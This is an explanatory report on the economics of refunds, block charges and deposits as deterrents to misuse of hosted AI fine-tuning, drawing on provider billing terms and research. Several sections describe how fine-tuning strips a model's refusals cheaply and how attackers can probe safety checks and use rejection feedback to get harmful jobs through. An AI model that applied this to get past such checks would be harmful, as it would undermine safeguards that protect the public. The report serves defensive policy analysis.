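# Fees, refunds and compute costs as a deterrent to misuse of AI fine-tuning services

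## How hosted fine-tuning is checked, and where a price can be attached

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a customer's own examples. A company might supply a few hundred support questions, each with the answer its best staff gave, and get back a version of a chat model that answers in the same way. Several AI companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads the examples, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer uses the result over the internet, usually without holding the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Customers can also use the service to make a model that helps people commit crimes, so providers check the jobs they receive and block some of them. Very little research has directly examined whether a customer should lose money over a blocked job, or whether that would deter people with bad intentions.

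### Why firms fine-tune, and why refusals weaken

The commercial case for fine-tuning is mostly about accuracy and running costs. Microsoft's *Unlocking business value with fine-tuning* says it gives businesses better results in their own field, faster responses and lower use of tokens, the fragments of text by which providers usually bill. *One Year of Tinker* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab's retrospective on its own hosted service, says a firm without such a service needs an infrastructure team, its own graphics processors, the software, and patience for failed runs. If a model's owner does not release the weights, a hosted service is the only way to fine-tune it.

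According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organizations on May 7, 2026, and will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining customers on January 6, 2027. Microsoft (2026), by contrast, moved one form of GPT-5 fine-tuning from preview to general release in May 2026, though only for customers it approves.

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo this. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed most of the refusals from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples and less than $0.20 in fees. Training models on ordinary public datasets, with no harmful intent, also weakened refusals, though less.

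That second result matters more for pricing, and newer work has examined it further. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using only harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. One model that had refused to explain how to rob a bank began to lay out a plan after training on 1,600 examples of general instructions and answers, but still refused after the same amount of training on school math problems. Across the experiment, general instruction data accounted for most of the loss of refusal, and math and medical questions for little of it. The models refused less even though a simple statistical readout of their internal states could still distinguish harmful requests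 from harmless ones.

However, a customer cannot rely on the kind of data to predict whether fine-tuning will make a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in two models trained on the same set of math problems, including the model that still refused the bank-robbery request in the other experiment. Differences in training settings or tests may explain the conflicting results. Fine-tuning can also cause other damage. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure computer code and found that they typically still refused explicit harmful requests but misbehaved across unrelated subjects.

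So an attacker and a careless but honest firm can end up with much the same model, and a provider that looks only at the model cannot tell which one it is dealing with.

### One job, from upload to use

OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* gives an example timeline for a single job. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model tries answers and a scoring program chosen by the customer rewards the good ones. The example job trains o4-mini, which OpenAI has since scheduled for retirement, at $100 per hour of training. The last row of the table covers use, which the timeline does not include.

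| Stage | Time | Who bears the cost of the computing | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload and file validation | 10 minutes | Provider | Whether the file is in order |
| Data check | 20 minutes | Provider | Passed or blocked, sometimes with a reason |
| Queue and set-up | 1 hour | Provider | Nothing about the checks |
| Training | 4 hours | Customer, $400 | How well the model is learning the task |
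| Model evaluation | 30 minutes | Provider | Passed or blocked, with the categories that failed |
| Use | Open-ended | Customer, by usage | How the model really behaves |

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that safety screening begins when a customer starts a job with an uploaded file, and that a file that has passed once can be used in later jobs without delay. Uploading a file alone therefore reveals nothing about the checks.

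The data check is the first point at which a provider can block a job for safety reasons. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a check for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content above a set severity. The sample message for a failed file lists the categories at fault and includes the instruction to "fix the data and try again". OpenAI's customers may learn less. The forum post *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* describes running the data through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged hardly anything. OpenAI then rejected the training file as unsafe, with an error that gave no threshold to aim for. This is one customer's account, but a second user replied with the same experience.

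After training, the provider runs a model evaluation, which tests the finished model before anyone may use it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and illicit advice, each with its own pass mark. If too many test answers fail in any one category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft tests the model in a simulated conversation and reports the results in a similar way. Researchers have proposed more extensive checks. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an AI agent investigate the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one, then assign a risk score. Such an agent takes more computing than a fixed test, and Egler and colleagues say its cost still needs to come down.

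Much more money is at stake when the model evaluation blocks a job than when the data check does. The data check comes before training, and in OpenAI's timeline the provider has by then spent half an hour on validation and screening. By the time the model evaluation blocks a job, the whole training run has finished and accrued $400 in charges. Either the provider or the customer must absorb that sum, and Microsoft is one provider that does.

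Any harm to other people mostly happens later, when the fine-tuned model is used. Because the provider runs the model, it can still monitor inputs and outputs, and can withdraw the model or close the account. Honest customers know that this could happen to them. In an older forum post, *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model*, a customer had filtered every training prompt, but the resulting model still occasionally gave violent or discriminatory answers, and the customer feared losing the account.

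### Probing and evasion

A probe is a job that someone submits to learn what the checks let through. Evasion means getting a harmful job past the checks and into use. Both are misuse, but a probe can succeed even when it is blocked, if the sender learns something useful from the block or the message that comes with it. An attempt at evasion fails if it is blocked, even if the attacker learns something from it.

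A charge for blocked jobs would therefore fall much more heavily on an attacker who probes the checks than on one who evades them at the first attempt. The first expects to be blocked often and would pay each time, while the second would pay only for training. How strongly the charge deters an attacker depends on how much they still have to learn by trial and error. An attacker using a method that others have already tested may not need to probe at all.

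A fee on repeated submissions would also fall on honest customers who are still learning what the provider accepts. Providers invite blocked customers to revise their data and resubmit, so a firm that takes three rounds to clean up a dataset may look in the provider's records much like someone probing the checks. Naming the failed category in a rejection message saves an honest customer days of guesswork, but it also shows a prober where to look.

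### What a provider can make a customer lose

Cost imposition means making misusers spend more money, computing or time, or lose accounts, without making misuse impossible. The simplest way to do this is through the training price, which every customer pays whether or not the checks flag the job. Prices range from the $0.20 that Qi and colleagues spent to well above the $400 in OpenAI's example. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* mentions an automatic pause once a job has cost $5,000.

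When a provider blocks a job, it can also withhold the refund, keeping some or all of the training price, or add a separate fee. Both are block charges, a term that covers any money a customer loses because the provider blocked a job. Partial refunds already exist for jobs that customers cancel themselves. According to Together AI's *Understanding refunds when canceling fine-tuning jobs*, the company charges for the training steps already completed and returns the rest.

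Withholding a refund has two weaknesses. It does not penalize a job that the data check stops, because no training has taken place and there is nothing to refund. Where the price depends on the amount of data or training time, the penalty also grows with the size of the job, and an attacker's job can be tiny. OpenAI's minimum for supervised fine-tuning is ten examples, the same number that was enough for an attack in 2023. A firm denied a refund on a large, innocent job therefore loses far more than an attacker denied one on a small, malicious job. A flat fee avoids both problems, but the provider has to collect it afterwards, possibly from someone who used a throwaway account.

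A deposit deals with the problem of collecting a penalty, because the customer pays in advance, gets the money back after good conduct and forfeits it after abuse. Unlike a withheld refund, a deposit can also remain with the provider while the model is in use, so it can cover abuse that earlier checks missed. The drawback is that honest customers have to tie up money too.

Users also face burdens other than fees, such as waiting time, identity checks and the possible loss of their account. In OpenAI's timeline, an hour passes before a machine is free to start. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning to verified organizations, and Microsoft has a similar approval requirement for GPT-5. How much losing an account matters depends on what the account is worth to its holder and how easily that person can open a new one.

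Block charges and forfeited deposits fall only on customers whom the provider's checks have flagged, so they can be no more accurate than those checks. The training price, the wait and the identity check fall on everyone, but they can still separate attackers from honest users if the burden differs between the two groups. This is plausible for the identity check, since a criminal may lose a lot by revealing who they are and a registered company loses little.

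### Error rates, and what "harder" means

Three numbers describe how well the checks work and whom they catch. The detection rate is the share of malicious jobs that the checks block, and the false positive rate is the share of honest jobs they block. The base rate is the share of all jobs (or customers) that are malicious.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 jobs in a month and 100 are malicious, a base rate of 1%. Its checks block 60 of the malicious jobs (a 60% detection rate) and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones (a 1% false positive rate). These figures are invented, but the best version of Egler and colleagues' auditing agent achieved detection and false positive rates fairly close to these. If the provider charges $100 for every blocked job, the average charge is $60 per malicious job and $1 per honest job. But 99 of the 159 blocked jobs are honest, so honest customers pay $9,900 in total,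 while attackers pay $6,000.

Both descriptions are correct. The ratio of sixty to one is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, so it does not depend on the base rate, which is the share of jobs that are malicious. But the share of the bills that goes to honest customers depends heavily on the base rate. If only 10 of the 10,000 jobs are malicious, the ratio is still sixty to one, but about 94% of the blocked customers are honest.

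The false positive rate also counts flagged jobs from honest customers as errors, even though some of those jobs produce unsafe models. Egler and colleagues found that their agent sometimes gave harmless jobs high risk scores for understandable reasons. For instance, a model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. A provider may be right to block such a model, but fining the customer is harder to defend.

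There could be many such cases. If a provider blocked every model whose compliance with harmful requests rose by 10 points, the cutoff that Cao and colleagues used in their analysis, it would have blocked 61% of the harmless jobs in their experiment. If the provider also detected 60% of attacks, it would charge attackers and honest customers at about the same rate. No provider is known to use that cutoff, and the five datasets in the experiment are not a sample of real customers' jobs, so 61% is not an estimate of an actual false positive rate. Compliance also differed by as much as 26 points between runs that used the same model and data but a different random seed. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some runs landed above the cutoff and others below it. An honest customer whose model scores near a provider's cutoff could therefore be charged for one run but not for an identical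 job run again.

Even a ratio of sixty to one doesn't show how either party will respond. An expected loss of $60 will not stop an attacker who values the model at thousands of dollars, but it may well stop one who can fine-tune a freely downloadable model instead. Losing $100 hardly matters to a large company but may make a student give up. Whether a charge falls harder on attackers than on honest users depends on how many of each it drives away, as well as how much each pays.

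## What providers charge when a job is blocked

Microsoft is the only provider known to have published a refund rule for jobs that its safety checks block, which is that the customer pays nothing. OpenAI does not charge for running its checks, but its billing guide has no rule for a model that fails them after hours of training. Thinking Machines Lab gives almost no refunds. No provider is known to add a separate fee when it blocks a job.

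### Published terms

As of November 2025, Microsoft did not charge for a job that failed because of harmful content in the training data. It also waived the training charge if it refused to deploy the finished model because the model gave harmful answers. No later change to these terms is known.

The terms list GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, but not GPT-5 or o4-mini, which Microsoft also offers for fine-tuning. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) opened o4-mini training in more than 13 cloud regions. A customer training one of these newer models cannot be sure of a refund, and a reinforcement job can cost $5,000 before Microsoft pauses it. *Plan and manage costs for Microsoft Foundry*, the company's general guide, has no rule for blocked jobs. According to the guide, an error code alone does not determine whether Microsoft bills for a request, so customers should rely on their invoice. As of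 May 2026, Microsoft charged for training by the token or by the hour, depending on the model, and then charged an hourly hosting fee for each deployed model, even an idle one. A customer whose job is blocked does not pay the hosting fee, because there is no model to host.

As of August 2026, OpenAI bills reinforcement fine-tuning only for training time, prorated to the second, so a job that fails the data check is free. OpenAI's billing guide has no explicit rule for models that OpenAI blocks after training, and the guide's general principles conflict on this point.

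OpenAI charges for fine-tuning when training completes, fails, or stops at the customer's request. A customer's event log in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* shows that OpenAI created the fine-tuned model after 45 minutes of training and only then tested it against its usage policies. Under that rule, a customer whose model failed the test would owe the full price. The guide's exemption for failed runs would not help, because it covers training work lost through OpenAI's own errors. But OpenAI also tells customers that they pay only for work "retained in your model or that you intentionally abandon". A customer who never gets to use the model could argue that the work was neither retained nor intentionally abandoned.

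The wording suggests that customers are charged for blocked jobs, but the only account of what happens in practice suggests they are not. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a customer called thomas11 protested after OpenAI flagged a $500 job for harassment. The customer later reported that OpenAI's automated support agent had said nothing was deducted because the job had failed. This is weak evidence of a general policy, because it is one person's report of a chatbot's answer and may not have concerned reinforcement fine-tuning.

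Together AI's rule on partial refunds, last updated on August 6, 2025, covers only jobs that customers cancel. If Together also charged for completed steps when it blocked a job, customers would pay nothing for a job blocked before training and the full price for a model blocked after training, when every step would be complete.

The strictest published terms on refunds are in Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, last updated on January 10, 2026. All fees are final unless the law requires a refund, including prepaid credits, which expire after a year. The company reserves the right to monitor customers, without promising to do so, and to suspend them immediately for breaking its rules or for suspected fraud. The terms do not describe a data check or a model evaluation. Suspended customers still owe any charges that accrue during the suspension, and the company accepts no liability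 for losses the suspension causes. If the company ends the contract because of a breach, the customer loses the 30 days that other departing customers get to download their data and stored models.

An abuser who loses access could also lose any unspent prepaid credits. Unlike a deposit, however, these credits aren't refunded to honest customers either, so they don't reward good conduct. The balance at risk can also be very small. According to *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026), Thinking Machines Lab's price for training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose to $0.44 per million tokens in July 2026. At that price, training on ten million tokens costs $4.40. Losing access to stored data and models could hurt much more, unless the customer has already downloaded them.

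Neither Google nor Amazon has a known rule on charges for blocked jobs. AWS's *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?*, a troubleshooting guide from Amazon's cloud business, covers permissions, regions and badly formatted files, but not safety blocks or charges. A Google customer complained in *Vertex AI Gemini 2.5 Flash Fine-Tuning Issue* of paying $579.33 for a tuned model that would not accept any messages. The cause appears to have been a technical fault, so the case doesn't show how Google treats safety blocks. It does suggest that Google can charge for a finished training run before the customer has a working model.

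### Who bears the $400

The charge for a blocked job depends heavily on the refund rule, as OpenAI's example job with four hours of training shows. The table adds a hypothetical $50 charge for a block and leaves out the cost of the checks.

| Policy | Blocked at the data check | Blocked at the model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Full refund | Customer pays nothing; no training has taken place | Customer pays nothing; provider gives up $400 |
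| No refund | Customer pays nothing; no training has taken place | Customer pays $400; provider gives up nothing |
| Refund plus $50 block charge | Customer pays $50; provider gains $50 | Customer pays $50; provider gives up $350 |

Microsoft's published terms match the first row. Thinking Machines Lab's fee rule matches the second. Together's cancellation rule would also match the second if the company applied it to blocked jobs. OpenAI fits one of these two rows, but which one is unclear from its guide.

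The $400 is the price charged to the customer, and the provider's own costs are probably lower. How much the provider loses by refunding it depends on how busy its machines are. The provider loses little more than the cost of electricity if the machines would otherwise have been idle, but it loses a sale if another customer was waiting to use them.

Without refunds, the same training data can cost a customer nothing or $400, depending on which check catches the problem, and the customer has no control over that. A provider that takes payment in advance could remove the difference by also keeping the $400 when the data check blocks a job, but it would then be charging for training that never happened, which is in effect a block charge of $400.

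The refund rule also affects the provider's incentive to check data well. A provider that refunds blocked jobs in full saves up to $400 of wasted training each time its data check catches a bad job that the model evaluation would otherwise have stopped. A provider that gives no refunds earns $400 if the model evaluation stops the same job, but nothing if the data check catches it first. It might still want a good data check to protect its reputation, but it would have less financial reason to pay for one.

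The differences grow with each blocked attempt. Suppose an honest firm fails the model evaluation twice and passes on the third attempt. It pays $400 in total with full refunds, $500 with refunds and the $50 block charge, and $1,200 with no refunds. An attacker who needed three attempts would pay the same, so the refund rule could affect whether the attack was worth trying.

These totals may be too low for some reinforcement fine-tuning jobs, because customers can have a second AI model score the answers during training, and OpenAI bills separately for the tokens its own scoring models use. A refund policy would need to specify whether it covers that charge, and Microsoft's waiver refers only to "the training run".

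### What a failure message tells the customer

Customers can avoid a second charge more easily if they know why the first job failed. Microsoft's sample messages name the failed categories but do not identify the training examples at fault or give a score. Microsoft sets the thresholds, and customers cannot change them. The only result it keeps from the model evaluation is whether the customer may deploy the model. If Microsoft charged for blocked jobs, a customer who disputed the charge would have little evidence.

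When a job fails, OpenAI returns an error code, a readable message and, where relevant, the name of the faulty input, usually the training or validation file. These details may still not explain why a training file was rejected. A customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* complained that the company had not explained what triggers such blocks.

Amazon's customers can see whether a job failed during validation, data processing or training, according to AWS's *Monitor your model customization job* (2026), but none of these stages is specifically a safety check. Thinking Machines Lab commits to making reasonable efforts to notify customers in writing when it suspends them. Its terms include nothing about messages for individual jobs.

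A job can also stop because a safety check malfunctions. The customer whose event log shows the order of OpenAI's steps had three training runs fail this way. Each time, the model evaluation crashed with an internal error and used up its three retries. If a provider charged for every job that ended at the model evaluation, it would have charged this customer three times for its own fault. A workable charge for blocked jobs therefore requires a record of whether the model failed the safety test or the test did not run properly.

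### OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve platform, where customers could start fine-tuning jobs without negotiating a contract. According to Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, it shut out new organizations in May 2026 and planned next to cut off customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, then to end new jobs on January 6, 2027.

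OpenAI gave developers commercial and technical reasons for winding down fine-tuning. In an email that Sawers quotes, the company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which has an interest in fine-tuning's decline because it sells tools for working with AI models without retraining them, but the reasons are quoted from OpenAI. One customer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* suspected a shortage of computing power instead. There is no evidence that misuse, or the cost of checking for it, led to the decision.

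OpenAI has said that existing fine-tuned models will remain available until it retires the models on which they are based. *Deprecation notice* lists o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on October 23, 2026. They are among the seventeen models that Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) counted as due to close that day. The $100 hourly rate was for training o4-mini, so it is now useful mainly as an example of how a provider can bill for training.

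OpenAI is due to remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions from its API on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). A customer who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day could therefore have only about eight days to use the result. Even a job that passes every check can lose its value quickly if the provider retires the base model.

Several hosted services remain open. Google still offers tuning through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses, although in May 2025 it retired the last model that customers could tune directly through the Gemini API, according to a reply to Cristobal in *Gemini API fine-tuning disabled?*. As of August 2026, Google Cloud's *Tuning API* listed supervised and reinforcement methods for Gemini models. Sawers also names Amazon Bedrock, where business customers can fine-tune Anthropic's Claude. Customers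 can tune models with downloadable weights through Thinking Machines Lab or Together. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes the company's newer service, which trains models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi.

Microsoft offers GPT-5 fine-tuning on its own cloud and has extended training of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for existing customers. Once OpenAI stops accepting jobs in January, Microsoft will be the main remaining host for fine-tuning OpenAI's closed models. Its policy of not charging for blocked jobs will then affect more customers, particularly if Microsoft confirms that the policy covers GPT-5.

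## When a charge for failed attempts stops an attacker

An attacker can submit another malicious job after a provider blocks one, but with a block charge they pay for each failed attempt. The charge's effect depends on how many failures the attacker expects before a job gets through and how much that job is worth to them.

### The expected cost of one success

Let d be the detection rate, and suppose each attempt is blocked with probability d, independently of earlier attempts. An attacker who keeps trying until one gets through then needs 1/(1 − d) attempts on average. All but the last are blocked, so the average number of blocked jobs is 1/(1 − d) − 1 = d/(1 − d).

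Let c be the money and effort that the attacker puts into each attempt and cannot recover, and let F be the block charge. The expected cost of one success is then:

c/(1 − d) + F × d/(1 − d)

An attacker who cares only about average profit will not start if this expected cost is higher than V minus the value of their outside option. V is the value of a fine-tuned model that has passed the checks, and the outside option is the attacker's best alternative if they give up on the service.

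In this simple model, if a charge doesn't stop such an attacker from making the first attempt, it won't stop them from making later ones unless they run out of money. After ten blocked jobs, the eleventh has the same chance of success as the first, and the attacker can't recover the money already lost by stopping.

The same reasoning applies to an honest customer, with the false positive rate a in place of d. On average, they pay F × a/(1 − a) in block charges for each job they complete.

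### A worked example

In tests, Egler and colleagues' auditing agent caught 56.2% of malicious jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. At those rates, an attacker can expect to pay 1.28 block charges per completed job and an honest customer about 0.01, so the attacker pays roughly 127 times as much in block charges.

Honest customers still pay most of the charges for failed attempts if attackers are rare. If 1,000 customers each want one working model and one of them is malicious, the attacker expects to pay 1.28 charges and the other 999 customers expect to pay about 10.1 between them, which is 89% of the total. Attackers pay the larger share only if more than about one customer in 130 is malicious. If the charge is high enough to deter the attacker, honest customers pay the whole total.

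Suppose success is worth $10,000 more to the attacker than their best alternative, and c is zero. The charge then has to be at least $10,000 divided by 1.28, or about $7,800. That is 65 times the $120 that Egler and colleagues paid OpenAI for an average fine-tuning job. Honest customers would lose an average of $79 per completed job, because about 1 in 100 would be charged $7,800 and the rest would be charged nothing.

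The charge needed to stop an attacker falls quickly as detection improves. In the table, the attacker's gain is still $10,000. The third column assumes that the provider refunds the $120 training price of blocked jobs, and the fourth assumes that the provider keeps it but adds no charge.

| Detection rate | Expected blocks per success | Charge needed to deter, with refunds | Attacker's expected spending, with no refunds |
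|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | $40,000 | $150 |
| 56.2% | 1.28 | $7,800 | $274 |
| 90% | 9 | $1,111 | $1,200 |
| 99% | 99 | $101 | $12,000 |

A provider that detects 99% of attempts could deter this attacker just by keeping what the attacker paid for training, but one that detects only 20% would need a charge so large that few honest customers would risk it.

### What a full refund leaves

Microsoft's published policy of not charging for blocked jobs sets F to zero and takes the training price out of c. The attacker pays only for the training job that gets through. At a price of $120 and a detection rate of 56.2%, an attacker would expect to spend $120 if blocked jobs are free and $274 if they are charged at full price. An honest customer's expected bill would rise from $120 to about $121. Charging for blocked jobs would add much more to an attacker's bill than to an honest customer's,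 but an extra $154 will not stop anyone who expects to gain $10,000.

If a provider fully refunds blocked jobs, attackers mainly lose time and accounts. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes similar limits on people who copy a hosted model by training another on its answers. Suitable prompts are expensive to produce at scale, and providers set usage quotas, watch for coordinated activity and enforce their terms of service. Someone preparing malicious training data faces comparable obstacles even if every blocked job is free.

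The labor part of that cost may be shrinking. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) treats an attacker's payoff as the chance of success times its value, minus the cost of the attack. It argues that AI lets attackers achieve more success for the same money, so targets that used to cost too much to attack become worthwhile. If an AI agent can prepare and revise a dataset, a provider that relies on the tedium of that work to deter attackers may soon lose that deterrent.

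A provider can also close the account behind a blocked job. For an attacker, a ban acts as a block charge equal to the cost of a new account, including any identity check. If the provider bans after every block and refunds the training fee, a new account would have to cost about $7,800 to deter the attacker in the example. An account that takes minutes to open with a new email address costs far less. An established company can lose far more from a ban than an attacker does, because its fine-tuned models and products may depend on the account.

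The price of a new account also limits what the provider can collect by billing afterwards, because an attacker who receives a $7,800 bill can abandon the account and open another. To collect more, the provider must take a deposit or know who the customer is.

### Attempts that are not independent

The formula assumes that all malicious jobs are equally easy to catch, but Egler and colleagues' 56.2% is an average over eight kinds of attack with very different detection rates. Suppose, for example, that the checks catch half of all attack methods 92.4% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, which gives the same average. An attacker using an easily caught method would then expect about 12 blocks per success, while one using a rarely caught method would expect only 0.25. At $7,800 per block, the first attacker's expected charges would far exceed the profit, but the second would keep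 most of it. Deterring the second attacker would take a charge of $40,000 per block.

Attackers do not need to know in advance which kind of method they have. If the two kinds are equally common, then after a single block the odds are more than four to one that the method is easily caught. A sensible attacker would then change methods, having paid at most one charge.

Some of the variation comes from the checks themselves. Egler and colleagues audited each model 20 times, and the risk scores differed between runs. A provider that audits an unchanged job again when it is resubmitted therefore gives it another chance to pass. Keeping the earlier verdict would prevent that, but an honest customer's job that was wrongly rejected would then stay rejected.

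Honest customers' failures also tend to repeat. If the checks reject the same 1% of honest datasets every time, those customers pay for every attempt and never get a model. Five attempts at $7,800 would cost $39,000. The formula is based on random errors, so with a false positive rate of 1%, it gives a blocked honest customer a near-certain pass on the second try.

Some evidence supports the second pattern. One of the five harmless datasets in Egler and colleagues' tests, about the role of proteins in disease, got high risk scores because the agent mistook it for false medical information. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a job that Microsoft blocked for violent content. The customer could not remove the flagged examples because they were essential to the classifier, a model that sorts content into categories. The customer in *Fine-tuning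 blocked* had one dataset rejected for GPT-4.1, its two smaller versions and every GPT-4o model, although it was accepted for GPT-3.5. A customer in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* cut a dataset from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI would accept it. The last three accounts come from people with a grievance and don't show how common the problem is. But with a charge for failed attempts, each of these customers could have paid several times for one project.

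A change on the provider's side can also make many honest customers' jobs fail at once. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer retrained a model on a dataset that had passed before, using the same settings and random seed, and it failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again, and that customers might need to wait a day or two before retrying rejected jobs. Under a block charge, the provider would have owed refunds to everyone affected by that fault.

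### What free feedback is worth to a prober

Attackers also learn from each block, which improves their odds on the next attempt. Suppose the detection rate starts at 56.2% and halves after every block because the attacker finds out what to change. The expected number of blocks before success is then 0.74, compared with 1.28 at a constant detection rate. The charge per block needed to deter an attacker who would gain $10,000 from success rises from $7,800 to about $13,400.

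The best measurement of the value of cheap feedback comes from chat models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable way of getting a model to comply with more than three-quarters of harmful requests in a given field. Their estimate has the same structure as the formula above, multiplying the price of one test by the number of tests per candidate method and by the number of candidates an attacker tries before one works.

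The study compared two ways of spending the money. A frugal attacker tries each candidate jailbreak on a handful of requests, drops the weak ones and runs a full test of about a hundred requests only on the rest. A blind attacker runs the full test on every candidate. Depending on the field, breaking xAI's Grok 4.5 cost the frugal attacker $102 to $206 and the blind one $719 to $954. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the frugal attacker spent $307 to $581 and the blind one roughly $1,900 to $6,200. These ranges exclude biology, where no universal jailbreak turned up for either model. Screening therefore cut the cost by a factor of about 5 to 11. A single trial request per candidate was enough to achieve most of the saving, reducing the median cost for Gemini from $3,300 to $323.

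When refusals are refunded, someone probing a fine-tuning service gets the same kind of cheap test, because they can discard rejected datasets and pay for training only when one passes. No comparable measurement is known for fine-tuning, where each attempt takes hours rather than seconds, so the saving may be quite different. But a small charge for each rejection falls hardest on people who search this way. Fifty rejected datasets cost an attacker nothing under full refunds and $2,500 at $50 per rejection. If the checks wrongly reject 1% of honest datasets, the same charge costs an honest customer about 50 cents per dataset on average.

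The wording of a refusal also affects how much an attacker learns from a failed attempt. Microsoft's sample messages name only the categories of harm, but the message that Ayala received also gave a count, 70 for violence. A count is more useful than a bare refusal, to attackers and honest customers alike, because it shows whether a revision helped. A provider can discourage probing by charging for refusals or by explaining them less. Vaguer messages hurt every honest customer whose job fails, including those the provider might later reimburse, so honest customers could be better off with a modest charge and a clear explanation.

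Timm and colleagues also correct for near-duplicates. If ten working methods are variations on one idea, an attacker who has not thought of that idea will miss all ten, so the search takes longer than it would if the ten were unrelated. Their estimate therefore rises with the overlap between the successful methods. Estimates for fine-tuning need the same correction, because an attacker's successive datasets are likely to be edited copies of one another.

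### The price of deterrence

Security economists have studied a closely related problem, in which a defender pays for better protection instead of charging for failed attacks. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, adapted a Cold War model of weapons deployment. In their model, the defender first decides how much to spend on security. The attacker then chooses how many independent attempts to make, each with the same cost and chance of success.

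Suppose a successful attack is worth G to the attacker and each attempt costs c. Ebel and Mitra show that the attacker makes no attempts once the chance of success falls to 1 − e^(−c/G), which is very close to c/G when c is small compared with G. They call the amount the defender must spend to lower the chance of success that far the "Price of Deterrence". If a fine-tuning service keeps $120 from each attempt and the attacker stands to gain $10,000, the chance of success has to fall to about 1.2%, so the service's checks must catch about 98.8% of malicious jobs.

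Improving the checks by less than that can increase the number of attacks. In one of Ebel and Mitra's illustrations, the gain is ten times the cost of an attempt. By their formula, the attacker makes about 1.9 attempts when each has a 75% chance of success, because one or two are usually enough. If better checks cut that chance to 24%, the attacker makes 3.7 attempts, and at 9.5% the attacker makes none. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds falls from 93% to 63% and then to zero. But a provider that improves its checks from poor to mediocre can expect more malicious jobs, and if it refunds blocked jobs, it will give away more training.

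This is why the defender's best choice can jump between paying for full deterrence and spending nothing. In an example where the attacker stands to gain $100,000, the defender stands to lose the same amount, and each attempt costs $10,000, the defender should pay for full deterrence as long as the system's initial chance of being breached is below about 80%. Above that, the defender should spend nothing, because full deterrence costs too much and partial deterrence leads to more attempts. An AI provider has another reason to spend nothing that Ebel and Mitra's model doesn't include, because most of the harm from a misused AI model falls on other people.

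In Ebel and Mitra's model, the defender can only lower the attacker's chance of success. A charge for blocked attempts makes failure more expensive, so weaker checks can deter an attacker. Adding a $1,000 charge to the $120 that the fine-tuning provider keeps lowers the required detection rate from 98.8% to 89.8% for an attacker who stands to gain $10,000. Wrongly blocked customers, rather than the provider, pay for this improvement.

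This analysis assumes that attackers know the odds and want only to maximize their average profit. Ebel and Mitra name irrational attackers and large fixed costs as open problems. Fixed costs matter because an attacker who has already built a tool for preparing datasets pays little for each extra attempt.

### Attackers whom a price does not reach

Another approach is to make access harder for every visitor without a trusted certificate, without trying to tell who is malicious. *Security Without Detection* (Singh, Roy and Pushkala, 2025) calls this economic denial and proposes it for networks of small internet-connected devices such as sensors. These visitors must solve a computational puzzle for each request, wait longer after each failure, and sort through decoys and padded data. An attack is unprofitable if this costs more than the attacker stands to gain.

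Singh and colleagues' main example is an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts. They put the cost at $147, of which $144 is waiting time valued at $50 an hour and about $3 is computing. These figures contain arithmetic errors, and the inputs they give actually produce about $1,444 for waiting and 32 cents for computing. In both cases, nearly all of the cost is waiting time, and an attacker whose software does the waiting may value it at far less than $50 an hour.

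The paper also emphasizes the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's, which it puts at 29,000 to 1 in this example. That ratio is good for the defender's budget, but it doesn't deter attackers, who care whether a successful attack is worth more than the $147 it would cost them.

In tests on 20 devices, the measures slowed attacks by a factor of 32 to 560 and cut their success rate from 100% to between 8% and 62%, depending on the type of attack. The tests measured delay and cost but could not measure deterrence, because the attacks were simulations or recordings of real malware, with no attacker who could decide that continuing was no longer worth the money.

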